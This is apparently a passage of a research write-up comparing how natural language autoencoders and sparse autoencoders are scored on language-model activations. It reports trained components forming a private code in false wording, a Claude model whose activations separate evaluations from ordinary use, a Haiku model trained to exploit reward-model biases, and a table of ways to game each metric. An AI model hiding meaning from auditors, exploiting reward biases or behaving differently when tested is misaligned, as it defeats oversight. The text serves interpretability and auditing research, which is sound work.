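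A few true details may also account for much of the score. Claude nearly always quoted the final token of the text correctly, even when it was writing falsehoods. Another NLA, warm-started only on the closing paragraph about that token, reached an FVE of 0.67. Similarly, in tests on Gemma-3-12B, removing the last of a description's three paragraphs increased reconstruction error far more than removing the first two.

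In the worst case, the verbalizer and reconstructor develop a private code. Dingeto trained pairs of them on artificial stories and marketplace scenes whose contents were known exactly. In all five standard runs, the reconstruction came to depend on false wording. This wording had little effect on an independently trained reconstructor, but true claims still affected its output. Comparing FVE under the two reconstructors could therefore help expose a private code, though results from artificial data don't show how common such codes are in released NLAs.

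A description can also be accurate and score well but add nothing, because the reconstructor can rely on text quoted from the input. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor on the last 12 tokens of the input instead of a description, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. Their NLA that uses activations from 12 positions scored about 0.8, and its longest word-for-word quotations averaged 11.2 tokens, compared with 2.8 for an ordinary NLA. On Qwen2.5-7B, another reconstructor reached 0.81 from the exact last 64 tokens.

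Bazzani and Mossing's other tests suggest that quotation isn't yet a serious problem. But an auditor already has the input text, so an NLA's score of 0.7 or 0.8 would be easier to judge alongside the score that an explanation can reach by only quoting that text.

### What squared error cannot reward

Even with a perfect reconstructor, squared error gives no credit for true information that leaves the average of the possible activations unchanged. Lek and colleagues prove this for activations and reconstructions of length 1. Let μ(z) be the average of the activations that share a description z, known as the conditional mean. The best reconstruction points in the direction of μ(z), which leaves an expected squared error of

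2 − 2‖μ(z)‖

A description can therefore lower the error only by changing the conditional mean. Lek and colleagues illustrate this with an activation that is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. The table compares their "horizontal" description with two others.

| Description | Information | Average of the remaining directions | Lowest expected squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
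| None | 0 bits | (0, 0) | 2 |
| "Horizontal" | 1 bit | (0, 0) | 2 |
| "Right or up" | 1 bit | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.59 |
| "Right" | 2 bits | (1, 0) | 0 |

"Horizontal" and "right or up" each rule out half of the possible directions, but only "right or up" gets a higher reward. Right and left average to zero, so knowing that the activation is horizontal doesn't help choose a single reconstruction.

This objective would then give an NLA that can't distinguish right from left an incentive to guess. A correct but incomplete statement scores no higher than an empty one, so adding a detail that may be false doesn't lower the score on average. Real activations seldom cancel so exactly, and Lek and colleagues don't measure how much information the objective misses in practice.

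Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation as well as the description, and the reconstructor has to remove the noise. In an example from Lek and colleagues, the true activation is (1, 0), or right, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.6 in each coordinate, and the noisy copy after rescaling is (0.55, 0.5). Without a description, right has a probability of about 51% and up about 44%, so the best estimate lies between them, near (0.48, 0.41), with a squared error of 0.44. The description "horizontal" rules out up, which moves the best estimate to (0.91, 0) and reduces the squared error to 0.008.

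The reward adds up the errors over many noise levels. With very little noise, the noisy copy already reveals the activation, and with only noise, only the conditional mean matters again. At the levels in between, a description improves the reward by ruling out possible activations. With ideal denoisers, the total benefit equals the information the description provides about the activation across that range of noise. In the four-direction example, this is almost exactly the one bit that "horizontal" provides.

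The table compares the resulting descriptions with those from ordinary training. The judge's classification accuracy indicates how informative they are.

| Model | Training objective | Unsupported or contradicted claims | Writing defects per description | Classification accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Squared error | 83.7% | 1.63 | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Denoising | 71.9% | 0.99 | 80.3% |
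| Gemma-3-12B | Squared error | 77.8% | 1.38 | 84.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Denoising | 60.8% | 0.89 | 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Squared error | 81.3% | 1.50 | 77.5% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Denoising | 72.8% | 0.75 | 78.4% |

The descriptions are about as informative by this measure, and they make fewer unsupported claims and are clearer. On another task, predicting whether the model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification, Flow-NLA did slightly worse on Qwen and Apertus and better on Gemma.

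Most of the claims are still unsupported, and it isn't clear why their number fell. The denoising reward gives credit for more kinds of information but, as Lek and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't directly reward true wording more than false wording that works equally well. They also changed the reconstructor's warm start and scored descriptions with a running average of the reconstructor's weights, so the new objective may not explain the whole difference.

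A discarded version of the method gives further evidence that FVE measures only the mean. Its reconstructor generated samples of the activations that a description might refer to. During training, FVE rose from 32% to 50%, but the samples became too alike. Outside the 64 largest principal components, their variance fell from 96% to 78% of what it should have been.

### Evidence that the words still matter

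The strongest evidence on the other side is that the reconstructor mostly relies on the ordinary meaning of NLA descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. FVE fell only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. These changes would probably have broken a code that relied on particular words or their order. Dingeto likewise found that a released Qwen NLA's score held up under paraphrasing but fell sharply when he masked the content words.

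However, a faithful paraphrase keeps false claims as well as true ones, so the test doesn't distinguish them. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead rewrote descriptions to remove contradictions, FVE dropped substantially. At least one of two contradictory claims must be false, so some false claims probably helped the reconstructor, although the rewriting may also have removed true information. In an example from Lek and colleagues, the source text gives a performer's real name, and the NLA's description gives several wrong names. Together, the wrong names still indicate that the passage is about someone's real name.

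Deleting claims one at a time gives more direct evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that, on average, removing a true claim increased the reconstruction error more than removing a false one, which suggests that the reconstructor relies more on true claims. But deleting a false claim related to the text also increased the error more than deleting an unrelated one, and the results were too noisy to identify which individual claims were true. Claims that recur in the descriptions of neighboring tokens are also more likely to be true.

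Dingeto tested whether the details themselves matter by replacing one specific claim at a time with a false alternative. Only about 2% of the 1,517 changes noticeably affected the reconstruction. He treats this as a lower bound because the test is not very sensitive. In a control where the activation was known to contain a topic, the test detected that topic only 28% of the time.

The deletion and replacement results are compatible. Deleting a claim that a text mentions King Jungjong also removes the clue that the subject is Korean history. Replacing his name with another Korean king's keeps that clue, so the reconstruction may hardly change. True claims can therefore improve reconstruction on average even if getting a particular name right makes almost no difference.

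### What a change of unit could fix

For any fixed set of activations, the equivalent rank and the Gaussian bit figure never reverse FVE's ranking of two methods, so neither could correct the ranking of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's mixed dictionary above the true one. On the 1/i spectrum from the earlier examples, the two Qwen NLAs with FVEs of 0.68 and 0.70 would be equivalent to 238 and 284 components. The gap looks larger in these units, but it doesn't show which NLA makes more plausible claims.

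The conversion is more helpful when the scores being compared come from different activations. If both models had a 1/i spectrum, an FVE of 0.61 in 16,384 dimensions would correspond to 297 components, more than the 284 for an FVE of 0.70 in 4,096 dimensions. A difference like this could explain some of the mismatch between the Opus 4.6 NLA's low FVE and its good results. Checking this would require the spectra of the Claude models' activations.

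Measuring the information in the text itself could fix the conditional-mean problem. "Horizontal" would then count as one bit even though it doesn't improve the reconstruction. This requires estimating the mutual information between activations and descriptions, because a bit count calculated from FVE misses the same information that FVE does. Measuring lost prediction quality could give more weight to low-variance information that the model uses, perhaps including some of what was lost in the math test. But SAEBench shows that this measure still wouldn't reveal whether an SAE has separated its concepts well.

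No conversion could show that a description is false. Suppose a verbalizer swapped "French" and "German" in every description, and the reconstructor swapped them back before reconstructing the activations. The reconstructions would not change, so neither would the FVE, the equivalent rank or the loss. The mutual information would also stay the same, because the swap is reversible. But many true claims would now be false. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* makes the more general point that text can contain enough information to identify an activation without describing it correctly.

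Claims about what the model believes are harder to check than claims about the input, which can be compared with the input itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLAs for Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested more often in evaluations than in ordinary use, and less often after edits made the evaluations more realistic. This suggests that the activations encode a difference between the two settings. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out, that difference could be the artificial style of the prompts rather than a belief that the model is being tested.

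Developers can reward accuracy directly when claims can be checked. Bazzani and Mossing added 50 training steps in which a language model rewarded true claims and penalized false ones. Claims about the text became substantially more accurate, and the only clear decline on their other tests was in sensitivity to injected concepts. When they had penalized false claims throughout training, the NLA learned to avoid errors by being vague. A description that had named particular universities and a Korean club became one about an academic event "involving Korean language or cultural participation". A measure of accuracy therefore has to account for how specific the claims are as well as how many are true.

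## How the choice of unit changes the conclusions

The choice of unit can change which method looks best and whether more training seems worthwhile, even when the reconstructions are identical. An invented example shows how far the units can diverge, and several published claims look different after conversion.

### Three codes with the same score

Suppose three methods each have an FVE of 0.7 on the running example's 1/i spectrum, where the first 100 of the 4,096 components hold 58% of the variance.

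- A fixed linear code sends the first 284 principal components at 8 bits each. All of its error lies in the later components.
- A sparse code like an SAE's sends 64 out of 16,384 directions, with an 8-bit weight for each. It explains 70% of the variance along every component.
- A text code sends a 500-token description that carries at most 400 bits about the activation. It explains 80% of the variance along the first 100 components and 56% along the rest.

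The rise in loss depends on which components the model relies on. With the first component's variance set to 1, the sparse code has a squared error of 1.56 along the first 100 components and 1.11 along the others. In case A, each unit of squared error raises the loss by 0.1 along the first 100 components and by 0.01 along the others. Case B swaps the two rates. The sparse code therefore raises the loss by 0.156 + 0.011 = 0.167 in case A.

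| Code | FVE | Equivalent rank | Items sent | Bits | Rise in loss, case A | Rise in loss, case B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed linear | 0.7 | 284 | 284 numbers | 2,272 | 0.027 | 0.267 |
| Sparse | 0.7 | 284 | 64 weighted directions | about 1,110 | 0.167 | 0.127 |
| Text | 0.7 | 284 | 500 tokens | at most 400 | 0.120 | 0.174 |

The three codes have the same total error, so they tie on FVE and equivalent rank. The sparse code sends the fewest items, the text code uses the fewest bits, and the linear code increases the model's loss least in case A. In case B, the ranking by loss is reversed. The codes would also tie on loss if the model were equally sensitive to errors in every direction.

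Case A is probably closer to the average behavior of real models, because Lee and Heimersheim found that errors shaped like real activations do more damage in GPT-2 than evenly spread errors. But a real model's sensitivity doesn't divide so neatly at the hundredth component, and its loss wouldn't rise exactly in proportion to such large errors.

The ranking by bits depends less on the assumptions. At 4 bits per number instead of 8, the linear code would take 1,136 bits and the sparse code about 860. The linear code would be shorter than the sparse code only below about 2.7 bits per number, where rounding would add noticeable error.

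### Progress during training

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that an NLA's FVE grows roughly linearly in the logarithm of the number of training steps t:

FVE = a + b · ln t

This looks like steeply diminishing returns. On a 1/i spectrum, however, the share of the variance in the first k components is about (ln k + 0.577)/H, where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/4,096, or 8.9. Setting this share equal to FVE and solving for k gives

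k ≈ e^(H · FVE − 0.577)

Substituting the training curve for FVE then gives

k ≈ C · t^(bH), where C = e^(aH − 0.577)

The equivalent rank follows a power law in the number of steps. Suppose an NLA has an FVE of 0.4 after 10 steps and gains 0.1 with every tenfold increase in steps. Then b is 0.1/ln 10, or 0.043, and the exponent bH is 0.39.

| Steps | FVE | Rank, 1/i spectrum | Bits, 1/i spectrum | Rank, flat spectrum | Rank, 97% on first component |
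| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.4 | 20 | 36 | 1,639 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 48 | 91 | 2,048 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.6 | 117 | 226 | 2,458 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.7 | 284 | 554 | 2,868 | 1 |

On the 1/i spectrum, the first tenfold increase in steps adds 28 components and the last adds 167. With steps on a logarithmic axis, the FVE curve is straight and the rank curve bends upward. Each additional step still adds fewer components than the one before, because the last tenfold increase takes 9,000 steps and the first takes only 90. The number of components added per step would grow only if rank increased as a power of steps with an exponent above 1, which requires FVE to rise by more than 0.26 for each tenfold increase in steps.

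An improvement can look much larger in equivalent rank than in FVE. In the released run on Gemma-3-27B, FVE less than doubled, from 0.38 to 0.71, but on the running example's spectrum the equivalent rank would rise from 16 to 311.

The power law depends on the variances falling off as 1/i. If they fell off more slowly, as 1/√i, the rank would be roughly 4,096 times the square of the FVE. It would rise from about 680 to about 2,030 over the same training run, growing with the square of the logarithm of steps. If the variances fell off as 1/i², the first component would hold 61% of the variance, and the rank would rise from 1 to 2. Determining whether training is speeding up or slowing down in these units therefore requires measuring the spectrum of the activations after scaling them to unit length.

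A faster rise in rank also doesn't mean that the descriptions are becoming useful faster. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took four checkpoints of the verbalizer for Claude Opus 4.6 and trained them further to answer specific questions about activations. The checkpoints' performance did not rise steadily with the amount of reinforcement learning, and the warm-start checkpoint sometimes beat later ones.

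### Comparisons across models and layers

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues plot their NLAs' task scores against FVE, which they call "a model-agnostic measure of training progress". *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026), a study of GPT-2, describes FVE as "comparable across models and training stages". Both descriptions are true only at 0 and 1. In between, the same score can require very different amounts of detail.

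In Delisle and Tan's data, the 64 principal components after the first explain 66% of the content variance in Pythia-70M but only 26% in Pythia-6.9B. A content FVE of 0.5 therefore corresponds to fewer than 64 components in the smaller model and more than 64 in the larger one.

Dividing an SAE's unexplained content by what those 64 components leave unexplained partly adjusts for the spectrum:

| Model | Content unexplained by SAE | Content unexplained by 64 components | Ratio |
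| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-70M | 11.6% | 33.6% | 0.35 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 28.2% | 74.5% | 0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.7% | 69.3% | 0.36 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 21.0% | 52.2% | 0.40 |
| GPT-2 | 14.1% | 54.5% | 0.26 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 31.6% | 59.5% | 0.53 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B with bypass | 21.2% | 59.5% | 0.36 |

Before the adjustment, the SAE for Pythia-70M looks more than twice as good as the one for Pythia-6.9B, but afterwards they are almost equal. The ratio is between 0.34 and 0.41 for seven of the nine models, so most of the differences in unexplained content seem to come from the spectra. Qwen's standard SAE is unusually poor, but one trained after removing the first component is about as good as the others.

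None of these measures predicts which model loses the most prediction quality. Across the nine models, the rise in loss has a rank correlation of −0.08 with total unexplained variance, 0.15 with unexplained content, and −0.13 with the ratio in the table. Gemma-2-9B has the lowest FVE but the smallest rise in loss, and Pythia-70M has the least unexplained content but the second-largest rise. Nine models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, and losses aren't perfectly comparable between models with different tokenizers.

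The units give much more consistent results within a single model. Bypass reduced total error, content error and the rise in loss in all nine models. Models with larger relative gains in content also tended to have larger relative gains in loss (rank correlation 0.68).

Comparing layers has the same problem as comparing models. In Pythia-1.4B, the first component holds 93 to 94% of the variance at layers 3 and 12 but only 11% at the final layer. One component is therefore enough to reach an FVE of 0.9 at the two earlier layers. The final layer would need about 900 of its 2,048 components, if the variance of the i-th component is proportional to 1/i.

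FVE also can't show which layer has the information a researcher wants. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. An NLA just before the middle of the model produced descriptions that mentioned reward-model bias. Descriptions from NLAs two-thirds of the way through often mentioned particular biases, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected them.

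### An NLA's 0.7 and an SAE's 0.9

Ordinary differences in how researchers compute FVE could account for the whole gap between an SAE that scores 0.9 and an NLA that scores 0.7. Suppose the SAE's score is computed without subtracting the mean, and the mean makes up 30% of the average squared length of the activations. Subtracting it lowers the score to 0.86. If one component holds 60% of the variance around the mean and the SAE reproduces it exactly, the content FVE, which leaves out that component, is 0.64.

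The NLA's score already subtracts the mean and uses activations of unit length. If the first component accounts for 10% of the variance of those activations and the NLA reproduces it exactly, the NLA's content FVE is 0.67. The NLA is now slightly ahead, although the two scores still come from different activations.

A researcher could make the scaling match without retraining the SAE by running both methods on the same tokens, scaling the original activations and both sets of reconstructions to unit length, and recomputing the scores. The comparison might still put the SAE at a disadvantage, because it was trained on unscaled activations, which gives more weight to long ones.

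Two scores for the same model can differ in several of these ways at once. Bazzani and Mossing's score of about 0.8 on Qwen3-8B is for an NLA that takes in 12 tokens' activations together, while *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) reports explained variance for SAEs that encode that model's activations one at a time. The SAE scores don't subtract the mean, as the paper points out, and they leave out tokens with massive activations. These tokens are fewer than one in a thousand, but they would otherwise dominate the scores, and at layers 6 to 15 they account for essentially all of the reconstruction error.

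The choice of text can matter even more. Munigety reports that an SAE explains 99.7% of the variance in GPT-2's activations, and also cites the NLA range of 0.6 to 0.8. The SAE has a far easier task than an NLA for general text. Its activations come from the last token of sentences with a fixed pattern, in which two people go somewhere and one gives an object to the other. With 16 names, 7 places, 7 objects and a choice of giver, there are only 23,520 possible sentences, so 15 bits are enough to identify the sentence, and GPT-2 could then recompute the activation exactly.

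Even when scaling, target and tokens match, a fair comparison must also account for the length of the code. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) does this for SAEs and block-sparse codes, which switch on whole groups of directions instead of single ones. For an SAE, identifying 64 active directions out of 16,384 takes about 600 bits. If the directions come in groups of four, identifying 16 active groups takes only about 148 bits. Both codes also include 64 weights, so they have the same L0, but the block-sparse code is about 450 bits shorter.

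The block-sparse code has less freedom, so comparing the two codes at equal L0 would be unfair to it. *Structuring Sparsity* instead compares how many bits each needs to reach the same error. At a distortion of 0.2 on activations from DINOv3, a vision model, the block-sparse code needs fewer bits at every dictionary width and sparsity level tested.

An NLA and an SAE could be matched in a similar way. If the NLA's text carries at most 400 bits about the activation, an SAE with 16,384 directions and 8-bit weights would match that limit with about 21 active directions. Comparing the NLA with an SAE that has 64 or 100 active directions allows the SAE many more bits.

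Researchers can also skip the scores and compare the methods on a task. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an NLA and an SAE on generic text at the same layer, then gave them to an AI agent investigating the version of Haiku 3.5 described above. Agents with the NLA could find the root cause of the model's behavior without seeing its training data, while the SAE did not reliably help in any setup. The NLA gave no benefit when the agent could search only the pretraining documents, because a search for "reward model" found the answer almost immediately. The NLA's two language models started as copies of the model under investigation, so they already contained some knowledge of its training, an advantage that FVE doesn't reflect.

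### What each unit measures and how to game it

| Unit | What it measures | What it takes to compute | A way to game it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FVE | Closeness in squared distance | Reconstructions and the mean activation | Reproduce one dominant component, or leave out difficult tokens |
| Equivalent rank | Dimensions the reconstructions must cover | FVE and the variance spectrum | Score the method on whitened activations |
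| Gaussian bits | Bits sufficient for the same error, given only the spectrum | FVE and the variance spectrum | Score the method on whitened activations |
| Description length | Length of the code that the method sends | Frequencies of the code's parts or, for text, a second language model | Store the information in the decoder |
| Rise in loss or KL | Damage to the model's predictions | Running the model with and without the reconstructions | Encode little except the next-token prediction |
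| Loss recovered | The same damage as a share of the damage from deleting the activation | An additional run with the activation deleted | Use a baseline that severely damages the model |

The conversions take little compute once the reconstructions exist. Delisle and Tan's evaluations of PCA baselines and of the model's loss with SAE reconstructions took about 2 to 28 minutes per model. For an NLA, generating the descriptions takes the most compute, whichever unit the researcher wants.

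Whitening flattens the spectrum, which inflates the equivalent rank. After whitening, an FVE of 0.5 corresponds to 2,048 of 4,096 components, compared with 48 on the 1/i spectrum. A researcher could inflate the rank by accident, since whitening is a legitimate way to train an SAE.

Description length can easily be made misleadingly short because it doesn't count the decoder. For Munigety's sentences, a decoder could store all 23,520 activations in a table and look each one up from a 15-bit label. The code would be very short and the FVE would be 1, but the labels would explain nothing. Limiting the decoder's size would prevent this, and testing on new sentences would reveal it.

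A method could keep the loss low by preserving only the information used for the next prediction. In the model's last layers, a description listing only the likely next words and their probabilities might preserve the output well. But it could omit something an auditor cares about, such as a representation of the conversation as a likely test, if that doesn't affect the next word.

In Munigety's experiments, fifteen SAE directions that respond to particular names explained 31% of the variance, but GPT-2 still chose the right name on 98% of prompts after they were removed. But accuracy is a coarse measure. Removing a direction lowered the log odds of the right name over the wrong one by about 0.7, from an average of 3.7, so the loss could rise even when the model still chose the right name.

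### Which unit best predicts practical performance

No published study appears to test whether equivalent rank, bits or lost prediction quality best predicts how well a method performs on practical tasks. Such a study would need to cover several layers or models, because at a single layer only description length and loss can rank methods differently from FVE.

The closest evidence comes from Chanin, who examined six of SAEBench's tests of SAE quality. For four deliberately different SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, the average rank correlation between metrics was 0.44. For four similar variants of one design, it was only 0.08, so the choice of metric largely determined which variant seemed best. Mean squared error separated SAEs more clearly than any of the practical tests did. Only seven of 34 metrics reliably detected a difference between the similar variants, and four of those seven measured reconstruction.

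A precise measurement can still measure the wrong thing, but some practical tests also clearly miss certain faults. Chanin shuffled an SAE's decoder so that each weight was multiplied by the wrong direction. Accuracy on one set of classification tasks fell only from 85.8% to 85.7%, because the test uses only the weights. FVE and loss would reveal the fault, since the reconstructions would be wrong. Description length would not, because the weights and the labels of the active directions stay the same.

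Another SAEBench test measures how well an SAE can remove a misleading correlation from a classifier. On artificial data, a perfect SAE scored lower than 11 of 35 trained ones. A unit could therefore correlate poorly with a benchmark because the benchmark is unreliable.

Two other papers relate properties of SAEs to practical tasks but don't compare the units. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) tested 90 SAEs and found only a weak association between how easily a language model could interpret their directions and how well those directions steered the model's output. Kendall's tau was 0.298, so the same SAE scored higher on both measures in roughly 65% of pairs. After the researchers selected the directions best for steering, the association practically disappeared.

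*SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) uses SAE directions to forecast how fine-tuning will change a model's test scores in different subjects. On Gemma-2-9B, the correlation between forecast and actual changes was 0.78 for an SAE with an L0 of 13 and 0.65 for one with an L0 of 109. FVE usually rises with L0, so the SAE with the best forecasts probably had the lowest FVE of the five tested. However, the correlation didn't fall steadily as L0 rose, and the result comes from one fine-tuning dataset.

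Some papers already report much of the data needed for a direct comparison. For example, *Shaped SAEs* (2026) reports variance explained, loss recovered, and accuracy on 36 classification tasks from SAEBench and 113 additional datasets. Its loss recovered uses zero ablation as the baseline, so a comparison would also need the underlying losses. It would also need each layer's variance spectrum and the length of each SAE's code.
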